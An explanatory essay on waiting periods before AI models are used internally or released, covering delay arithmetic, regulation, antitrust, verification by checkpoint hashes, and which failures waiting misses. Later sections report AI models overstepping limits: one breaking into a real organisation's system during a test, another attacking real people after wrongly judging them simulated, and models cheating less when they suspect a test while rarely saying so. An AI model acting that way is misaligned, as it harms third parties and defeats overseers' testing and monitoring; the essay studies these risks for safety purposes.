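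Suppose each new model takes 300 units of research to build. A unit is what the lab's staff could do in a day without AI. With model A's help, the lab does 2 units a day. With each later model, it works 1.5 times as fast as with the one before, so it does 3 units a day with B, 4.5 with C and 6.75 with D.

The lab has just finished B. If it can use B immediately, it will finish C in 100 days. If it has to wait 60 days, it works with A in the meantime and completes 120 of the 300 units of work C requires. It then needs another 60 days with B to complete the remaining 180. The 60-day wait therefore delays C by 20 days, from day 100 to day 120.

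| Next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 days | 105 days | 120 days |
| D | 67 days | 71 days | 87 days |
| E | 44 days | 49 days | 64 days |
| Total | 211 days | 225 days | 271 days |

Three 60-day waits add up to 180 days, but E arrives only 60 days late. In general, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

This holds as long as the wait ends before the lab finishes the next model. The 60-day wait would have delayed that model by 30 days if B had been twice as fast as A, and by about five days if B had been only 10 per cent faster.

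METR's estimate gives a rough idea of how much a wait would slow progress today. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. At that rate, the company would lose about 25 days of progress if it used no AI for 60 days. It would lose less under Amodei's rule, because it could still use the previous model.

Lifland's projections are similar to Gould and Bostock's. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the period would postpone them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently support Gould and Bostock's result. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts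 in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording, so a real law might cause less delay.

### What happens if progress gets very fast

According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods in a nuclear reactor absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from growing out of control. The comparison fits better than you would expect from the modest totals.

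In the example, each model takes two-thirds as long to build as the one before. If that continued forever without a wait, the lab would build an unlimited number of models within 300 days of finishing B. No real lab could do this, since training takes time and computers are limited, but it is an extreme version of the runaway that Amodei fears, and any fixed wait prevents it. With a 60-day wait, a chain of models in which each helps build the next can grow by at most six models a year, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

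A 60-day wait slows a lab very little while new models take many months to build, but it would slow a lab more if they started arriving every few weeks. Gould and Bostock's totals suggest that even this stronger effect would delay superintelligence by only a few months. They contrast this with Amodei's September argument that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If the aim is to gain an extra year or two, a 60-day wait is too short.

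### A cheap way to get time for inspection

A defender of the proposal could reply, with good reason, that the purpose is to examine each model before it shapes the next, so total delay is the wrong measure. In the example, examiners have B for 60 days before it touches the next model, while the lab loses only 20 days of progress. Letting research continue with the older model means the wait does little to slow progress, but it also allows the inspection to happen with little loss to the lab.

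The waiting-period clause doesn't require anyone to test the model, but Amodei's other principles would fill part of this gap. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it. The government could also block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. If an agency could lengthen the wait, it would have a milder option than blocking use if examiners found something worrying on day 59.

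Until such a law exists, Anthropic's 14-day rule depends on the company choosing to act on what it finds. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which staff may use a new model only for safety testing until the wait is over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to show up, such as those involving memory, very long tasks or large groups of agents.

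Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work gives the model some real use during the wait and improves the company's defences sooner. Parekh notes that Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues. But a model that searches a company's systems for weaknesses has access to the information that an untrustworthy model could misuse. The exemption is reasonable if the model does this work under close monitoring, but much harder to defend if the model has unrestricted access to the network on its first day.

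### Patel's amendment: 90 days in public first

Patel supports the waiting period but would also bar a model from helping to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Patel expects labs to release their best models later and later, or not at all, because preparing a model for customers takes effort that could go into research, and each release may provoke the public or the government. The most capable models could then work on their successors for months without anyone outside the lab having used them.

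Patel also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor, since the lab needs good monitoring for both. Labs would still have time to prepare safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research. That would stop foreign rivals from using the model for research while American labs had to wait.

The amendment would add a huge variety of use, which a lab can't easily provide for itself. In 2025, OpenAI needed only about three days of public use to recognise the flattery it had missed in its own tests. But public use is a poor test of research work. Customers would not ask the model to design a training run, especially if it refused such requests, so a fault that appeared only in that work could go undetected for the 90 days.

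Patel's rule would also link two risks that don't always occur together. A model might behave honestly in the lab and still help a criminal who found the right wording. Under the rule, a weak misuse classifier would stop the lab from using that model for research. Someone who wants AI to slow down may welcome this, but it would give labs a strong reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, because the 90 days wouldn't start until release.

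### Should one lab wait while the others carry on?

Häggström, a mathematician, finds 14 days almost absurdly short. Even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and no progress happened during the waits, the rule would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Assuming no progress during the waits is generous to Anthropic. At the speeds in the example above, six 14-day waits would gain 28 days.

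Häggström objects more fundamentally to making the longer wait depend on what competitors do. Häggström argues that if a company thinks it may be on course to destroy the world, it should take any chance to delay that outcome, whether or not others do. Supporters call this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology could do so much good.

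The risk of waiting when competitors don't depends on a lab's lead. In the example, 14-day waits delay a lab by about five days per model, and a lab with a lead of a few months could probably stay ahead. Sixty-day waits delay it by 60 days over three models, which might use up most of that lead. This is a plausible reason for Anthropic to adopt the shorter wait on its own and ask for a law requiring the longer one.

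A law could instead require only the leading lab to wait. The leader would never lose much more than its lead, and its rivals would have less reason to hurry, because any that overtook it would then have to wait. But somebody would have to decide which lab was leading, which is hard when labs keep their best models private. The rule would also bring several labs to the same level at once, which could make the race between them closer.

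Competition with China is a harder problem for any American rule. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 126-day delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese labs did not wait too. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Lifland also thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show it is serious.

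In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes the others to match it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes them to build superintelligence faster, and that its best practice is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself says a company can encourage good practice without being in first place, though less powerfully. If Mowshowitz is right, a 14-day wait could be an improvement in itself and still do more harm than good, because it helps Anthropic justify staying at the front.

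### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors.

The charge doesn't fit the waiting period very well. Parekh reports that the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals rather than a start-up with a weaker model. The lab whose models were speeding up its research fastest would also lose the most from the wait. According to passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding AI companies liable for harm. A company seeking easy rules for itself would probably oppose both.

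The complaint is stronger against the rest of the plan. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one that has just reached the frontier. Anthropic already has such evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a newcomer.

### OpenAI would limit capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

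Such a limit would last until the safeguards were ready, like Anthropic's hold on general releases. But it would require a good measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

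Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

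These objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, but a waiting period also requires measuring capability, since the 60 days apply only if a new model is "significantly" more capable. An error matters less with a waiting period, because a lab that is wrongly included loses a few weeks, whereas a lab wrongly exempted from a capability limit could go on to build something dangerous.

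Amodei also wants capability limits. Another of the five principles would let the government block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The two companies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, and a law could use both methods. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge reliably whether safeguards are sufficient, and would rather limit how much computing power labs use for AI research. A regulator can count computers more easily than it can assess a model's character, but it would need to revise the limit regularly because better methods achieve more with the same computing power.

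### Who could check that a lab is waiting?

Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model, but not when its researchers start using one. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee. Parekh compares them to the supervisors that regulators send into banks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators permanent access. METR agreed to the role in October.

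An evaluator with access to the lab's computer logs could check which model ran on which machines and when, but the purpose of the work is harder to establish. Using a new model to study why an older one gives dishonest answers is safety research, but it may also produce a better training method. Anthropic's rule requires someone to decide how to classify such work. Under annawang's version, the evaluator would only have to check whether staff had used the model for anything except safety testing.

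annawang also suggests a way to fix the start of the wait. The lab would regularly save a copy of the model during training, called a checkpoint, and send an auditor its hash, a short code that changes if even one weight does. Suppose the lab files a hash on 1 March and the wait is 30 days. On 31 March, the auditor can calculate the hash of the model on the lab's research machines. If the two match, the lab had that exact model on 1 March and has waited long enough.

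The lab could keep training the model in the meantime and file new checkpoints, each with its own wait, so its researchers would always be using a version a few weeks old. An emergency exception would let the auditor release one checkpoint early to deal with a particular incident.

A matching hash can't show that the lab has no other model. A lab that wanted to cheat would not file the model it was using, so the auditor would still need people inside the company or a way to monitor its computers. The hash is most useful against a lab that is mostly honest but tempted to start a few days early or to swap in a newer version.

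### Could the labs just agree to wait?

A voluntary agreement would be quicker than a law, but competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

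The subscribers would have to show that the labs had an agreement. Several executives praising the same idea in public is weaker evidence of one than a shared timetable, such as a joint 60-day wait. Customers could argue that the wait delayed better products, and the labs would have to answer that safety justified it.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for labs to share test results or inspection methods, but they would probably want firmer protection for a common waiting period.

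Anthropic's 14-day rule largely avoids this difficulty because the company adopted it alone. A federal law should avoid it too, since the labs would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. The legal risk is greatest for a joint promise by the few companies whose models are close enough for the wait to matter.

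## Which failures does waiting miss?

Waiting misses a failure if nobody recognises a sign of it before the waiting period ends. A few more weeks would expose some of these failures, but others take years to appear, or never appear in the small group that has access to the release. For most of the missed failures, another measure helps more than extra time. The table groups them by why waiting misses them.

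| Why the wait ends too soon | Example | Detection time | What helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides the malicious code | xz backdoor, 2024 | 33 days | Checking the release against the public source code |
| | event-stream, 2018 | About 2.5 months | Reviewing new dependencies |
| The fault is very rare | A third of the faults in an IBM study | 5,000 years on one machine | Automatic failure reports from every machine |
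| The fault needs a different setting | A Claude model's break-in during a test, January 2026 | About 7 months | Limits on network access |
| Ordinary use never triggers the flaw | A way to crash OpenBSD | 27 years | Searching old code |
| The harm builds up slowly | Emotional dependence on chatbots | Unclear, and a four-week trial did not settle it | Following the same users for months |
| The model suspects a test | A Claude model in a UK government test, 2026 | More of the same testing may never reveal it | Monitoring real use and limiting permissions |

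### Attackers who hide from the first users

xz is a compression library that many Linux systems depend on. In February 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 with a backdoor in it. On Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and similar systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command on a machine without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the preparation back to October 2021, when Jia Tan sent the project a first, harmless improvement. Other accounts, probably fake, later complained that xz's maintainer was too slow and should hand over to somebody else. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing xz's releases.

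A seven-day cooldown would have delayed the XZ Utils backdoor but not stopped it. Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024, so a project with that cooldown could have installed it from 2 March. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, didn't discover the backdoor until 28 March. Debian's own waiting period also ended before the discovery. The package entered Debian's unstable branch in late February and moved to testing on 5 March.

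People saw warning signs during those 33 days. On 4 March, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors on Red Hat's systems at the backdoor's entry point. But the person in charge of fixing xz was Jia Tan, who published a false explanation on 8 March and changed the backdoor the next day to stop the errors. A year earlier, Jia Tan had also arranged to receive xz bug reports from Google's automated testing service. The delay therefore gave the attacker time to repair the backdoor as well as giving defenders time to find it.

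A much longer wait did work, though with a lot of luck. The backdoor reached development and test editions, such as the Fedora 40 beta, but Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* says it was still weeks away from the main Debian and Red Hat releases. Freund found it while looking into slow logins, and The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. Without it, the backdoor might well have passed the remaining stages. Accounts that seem to have belonged to the attacker were already urging Debian to adopt the newest version.

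Checking the release archive against the public source code would have been a better defence. The script that inserted the backdoor was in the archive but not in the source repository. Extra files are normal in such archives, but this script differed from the standard copy. Within days of the discovery, Arch Linux and Haiku, two other operating systems, switched to building xz from the repository, which leaves out anything an attacker adds only to the archive. Reviewers would still have struggled with the rest of the backdoor, which was inside binary test files in the repository.

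The attack on event-stream, a JavaScript library with about 1.5 million downloads a week, lasted longer. In 2018 the library began to depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, which contained disguised code for stealing bitcoin from users of the Copay wallet. According to Snyk, nobody noticed for two and a half months, until a user reported a strange-looking dependency on 20 November. npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* says its security team heard about it on 26 November. A seven-day cooldown would have ended more than two months before the user's report.

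The malicious code in event-stream stayed hidden because it did nothing noticeable to most people who installed it. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered after about 4,700 downloads, when someone's laptop crashed. At its usual rate, event-stream would have had about 16 million downloads in the two and a half months before anyone found the code. Many of those would have been other versions, but even if only a tenth contained the code, it was downloaded over 300 times as often as LiteLLM's before being noticed. When malware is this hard to notice, it hardly matters whether one user in ten or one in a thousand installs an update first.

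Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) recommends waiting before installing new versions of software packages, but warns that patient attackers may respond by making their malware sleep until the waiting period is over. Malicious code that doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover, and scanners catch only the signs that somebody has written a rule for.

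A cooldown would still delay some patient attackers. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) describes attackers who publish a useful package, wait until their target depends on it and then add malware in an update. The update is new, however old the package is, so a cooldown delays it like any other.

If malware stays hidden after its release, waiting helps only if someone looks for it. Duan and colleagues scanned over a million packages from three registries and reported 339 malicious ones that the registries hadn't known about. The registries confirmed 278 of them. Three of the reported packages had more than 100,000 downloads each.

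### Faults that take thousands of years to appear

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of failures in nine of IBM's most widely used software products. He estimated how long, on average, one user would have to run a product before meeting each fault. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) sorts the results into eight groups, from one failure in 5,000 years to one in about a year and a half.

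The table shows five of these groups. The last three columns give the calculated average time before a particular fault would appear somewhere if many machines ran the software all the time.

| Time to appear on one machine | Share of faults | Share of failures that users meet | On 100 machines | On 10,000 machines | On a million machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 50 years | 6 months | 44 hours |
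| 500 years | 18.7 per cent | 4.4 per cent | 5 years | 18 days | 4 hours |
| 50 years | 5.2 per cent | 12.3 per cent | 6 months | 44 hours | 26 minutes |
| 5 years | 1.0 per cent | 23.7 per cent | 18 days | 4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1.58 years | 0.4 per cent | 30.0 per cent | 6 days | 83 minutes | 50 seconds |

A million machines accumulate a million years of use every year, which is why most of these faults appear only at full scale. If a company with a million customers ran a canary release on 1 per cent of them for two weeks, it would have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing any particular fault from the rarest group. After a full release, that fault would appear within about two days. The canary would need about six months to expose 63 per cent of the faults in that group, and a year and a half to expose 95 per cent.

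For most software, missing these faults is a weak argument against small trials. Of the eight groups, the two whose faults appear least often contain 61.6 per cent of the faults but cause only 2.9 per cent of the failures. A small trial would quickly find the faults in the two most common groups, which make up 1.4 per cent of the total but cause 53.7 per cent of the failures. Rare faults matter when a single failure is a disaster, as in an aircraft's controls, or when the software has so many users that rare failures happen every day.

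Adams's data is old, and Jones calls it tiny in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020). But it is one of the few public datasets that record how much people used the software, which IBM knew because it charged for machine time.

A later mathematical model explains why more testing gives such slow progress. The chance that a single fault survives *t* random tests is *e*^(−*Et*), where *E* is the share of tests that trigger it, so a common fault soon comes to light. But a large program has many faults with very different values of *E*. Once testers have removed the common ones, they are left with the rare ones. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, show that the failure rate of the whole program then falls roughly as

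*k*/*t*

where *k* is a constant for that program. Ten times as much testing therefore cuts the failure rate to about a tenth. It also finds a roughly fixed number of new faults. If testers find 20 faults between the 100th hour and the 1,000th, they will need until the 10,000th hour to find another 20.

Developers can avoid some of these failures by reviewing code for cases it doesn't handle. *Persistent Software Errors*, an analysis of problem reports from large projects, found that the errors that survive testing are mostly missing logic, where the code is simpler than the problem requires. This was true in both outages, since CrowdStrike's program didn't check how many inputs it had and Google's couldn't handle a blank field. For the faults that remain, automatic failure reports from every machine let developers respond to the first failure instead of waiting for complaints.

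Repairing every rare fault may not be wise, though. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. A repair for a fault that appears once in 5,000 years could easily introduce a more common one.

### Old code in a new setting

Months of trouble-free use are good evidence only about the conditions during those months. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that engineers usually can't infer from a program's success in one setting that it will work in another, even a similar one. A bridge that carries ten tonnes will probably carry nine, but a program can handle the inputs 9 and 11 but crash on 10.

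Brady and colleagues describe a familiar example from software companies. One team tests a program until failures become rare, then passes it to another team, which quickly finds several important bugs. The first team's tests were evidence only about the parts of the program they reached. Customers may use other parts, and the way they use a product also changes over time. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, Chillarege and Bassin (1995) studied faults in a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the conditions that triggered them kept changing.

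A waiting period can miss failures that depend on conditions that don't yet exist while the release is waiting. In the discussion that Jones took part in, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asks what anyone could learn from tests run before the year 2000 about a program's behaviour afterwards. You learn very little if the tests use the current date. Ladkin's answer is to design tests that cover both conditions, here by including dates after the change. Such tests take an afternoon, whereas a waiting period would have to last until the date arrives to catch the same failures.

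The first group of users can also be too small to expose some faults. In Google Cloud's 2025 outage, restarting the service overloaded its database only in the largest regions. Attackers also had little reason to target Anthropic's browser extension while it had 1,000 users. Engineers can simulate heavy traffic and hired testers can simulate attacks, but a waiting period includes these tests only if someone arranges them.

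An incident at Anthropic shows how long a fault can go undetected when a setting changes by accident. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took part in a hacking test. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, and it gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this only in August, while collecting old transcripts for METR. By then the finished model had been in public use for months.

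Anthropic had already scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three similar incidents, but this one was in a set that the scan missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

If the test had been properly sealed off, the same actions would have reached only practice machines, so thousands of properly sealed runs would have caused no harm and raised no alarm. Holding back Opus 4.6 for longer wouldn't have revealed the incident unless somebody had searched the transcripts. Blocking the network connection would have prevented the incident, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

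*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) responded after AI agents acted against real people during one of its tests. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened their internet access before resuming most of its work. It also began monitoring tests as they ran, which should cut detection time from months to minutes or hours.

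### Vulnerabilities that ordinary use never triggers

Developers fix most ordinary bugs fairly quickly. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reviews earlier research on how long faults last. In one study, developers fixed most faults within a day or a week of introducing them, though a significant number lasted over a year. In another study, of Mozilla and Eclipse, they fixed most faults within three months. A waiting period of a few weeks would catch many bugs like these.

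Accidental security flaws last much longer, with a median of about 71 months before publication in the npm study described earlier. An ordinary bug interrupts someone's work, and that person may complain. A security flaw often appears only when someone does something no ordinary user would do, such as sending a deliberately malformed message, so a million people can use the program for years without triggering it. This is how the flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD went unnoticed for 27 years.

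Datadog gives Spring4Shell, a flaw in a popular framework for Java programs, as an example of a vulnerability that would pass any cooldown. The cooldown doesn't cause this exposure, since a project without one would have installed the same flaw sooner. But while a version that has been available for a year probably isn't crude malware, a project shouldn't assume from its age that it is secure.

Searching the code for flaws works better than waiting, because a searcher can try strange inputs that ordinary users never enter. AI models have made such searches much faster, as Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox showed. A project then has to install the repair promptly, without waiting for its cooldown to end.

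### Harm that builds up over months

A chatbot could make some people lonelier or more dependent on it without any single conversation looking harmful. Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied this in a four-week trial published in March 2025. They randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end.

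This doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely, because people who were already struggling may have chosen to use it more. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, and every group had a chatbot. Even a careful four-week study of almost a thousand people therefore couldn't settle whether chatbots cause loneliness, and an ordinary two-week rollout that measured thumbs-up ratings couldn't have either.

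A staged rollout can give little warning of slow harms. Suppose a new model begins to harm some people after 90 days of daily use, and the developer gives it to 1 per cent of users two weeks before everyone else. When the first signs appear in the small group, everyone else has been using the model for 76 days. The developer then has two weeks to notice the pattern, work out the cause and act. To see the harm before the wider release, the developer would have to keep the model in the small group for more than 90 days, and might well have a newer model to release by then.

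Following the same people for months is more useful than delaying everyone. A developer could keep a randomly chosen group on the old version while another group uses the new one, and ask both at regular intervals how they are doing, even after the general release. That wouldn't protect the first people harmed, but it could show whether the new version caused the harm. The users would have to agree to take part.

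### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If the model behaves differently as a result, its developer can hold it back for months, test it every day and still misjudge how it will behave after release. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

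The effect of considering the possibility on a model's behaviour is much less certain. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task.

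These numbers can illustrate why more testing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model cheats in 34 per cent of real tasks but only 7 per cent of the tasks it takes for tests, and it takes 96 per cent of the developer's tests for what they are. The developer will measure a cheating rate of

0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34 ≈ 8 per cent

With 100 tests, the developer might get a result anywhere between about 3 and 13 per cent. With 100,000, the result will be very close to 8 per cent, and the developer will be much more confident in a figure less than a quarter of the true one. Extra days of testing reduce random error but not bias, because the new tests are biased in the same way as the old ones.

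Developers can't correct for this just by multiplying the result by four, because awareness can also make a model behave worse. During a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nobody real was involved. This seems right, since a model that can convince itself that a real person is simulated could do the same after release.

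Developers also don't know how much awareness of being tested changes the behaviour of most models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity and judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the report gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made.

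Reading what a model writes isn't a reliable way to find out whether it knows it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent. If that trend continues, a developer who counts how often a model says "this looks like a test" will record fewer cases even as the model gets better at recognising tests.

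More realistic tests should help. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, to separate test prompts from real ones. The classifier correctly identified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that they already looked artificial to the model. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, avoids much of this problem. Realistic tests are harder to create for an agent with access to a company's systems, because imitating a company convincingly takes a lot of work and testing the agent in a real company can cause damage.

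Even a very good test might miss deception. Apollo Research (2026) points out that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in evaluations and act differently once in use, and expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they recognise a test. Monitoring after release covers some of this risk because it examines what the model does when the consequences are real. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitors that check an agent's actions and can trigger automatic safeguards or call in a person.

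But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. That makes limits on permissions more important, because an agent without the password to a live database can't delete it, even if the agent thinks nobody is watching.

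## How long should the wait be?

A few days is a sensible wait for most routine software updates. An urgent security fix should usually go out immediately or within hours, while a new agent ability may need weeks. The best length depends on how quickly people find faults, how much harm a missed fault would do, and how much is lost with each day of waiting. Most waiting periods in use are based on evidence about the first factor, or on very little evidence.

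### What a late security fix costs

Some new versions repair a flaw that attackers know about or soon will. Once the repair is public, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. An attacker then looks for an input that triggers the flaw, uses it to crash the program, and turns the crash into control of the machine. Anyone still running the old version is exposed until they install the repair.

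Experts used to need weeks to turn a security patch into a working exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, point out that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. They also cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. To measure how much AI has shortened this time, these Anthropic researchers gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Without seeing the source code, it also turned 8 of 21 Windows patches into exploits that gave full control of a machine, for about $2,000 each.

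Besides having an exploit, a real attacker must find targets and avoid detection. The Firefox test also used the JavaScript engine by itself instead of the whole browser. But users are much slower to install patches. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates organisations' machines automatically, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of them and forces a restart only on day 11.

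Attackers have begun to work at a similar speed. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes the clearest case. On 31 August 2026, one person set a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The agents used two flaws disclosed four days earlier, broke into the first victim in under four hours and went on to compromise 395 organisations, half of them schools. Any school that waited a week after the disclosure to update would still have been vulnerable when the attack began.

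*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and write exploits for them. Attackers may not need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before its patch was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

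A staged rollout carries an extra risk when the new version is a security fix. Attackers can study the fix once the first 1 per cent of users have it, while the other 99 per cent are still waiting for it.

### How fast are attacks on average?

The published averages look contradictory because they start the clock at different moments and cover different flaws.

| What the figure measures | Earlier | Latest |
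|---|---|---|
| Google's mean time from a patch to the first attack | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7's median time until a flaw joins the US government's list of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Rapid7's mean for the same | 61 days | 28.5 days |

The first row comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and the last two from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*. Google's mean is negative because attackers exploited many flaws before a patch existed. Updating quickly can't prevent those first attacks, but it matters more once the patch arrives, because attackers are already using the exploit.

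AI probably explains little of the long decline in Google's figures. The mean had already reached −1 day by 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and organisational failures.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, has more reassuring figures. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found that attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Newly exploited flaws made up only 1.4 per cent of those published. Garrity calls the effect of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest". However, the data ends in June, before the attack on PaperCut.

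Attackers never use most flaws, so a few days' delay usually does no harm, but when they do want to use one, they may be ready within hours. For someone choosing a wait, this split matters more than the average. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that, of the flaws with public sample exploit code, attackers exploited 91 per cent within 48 hours and one within 35 minutes. That percentage presumably covers only flaws that attackers used at all.

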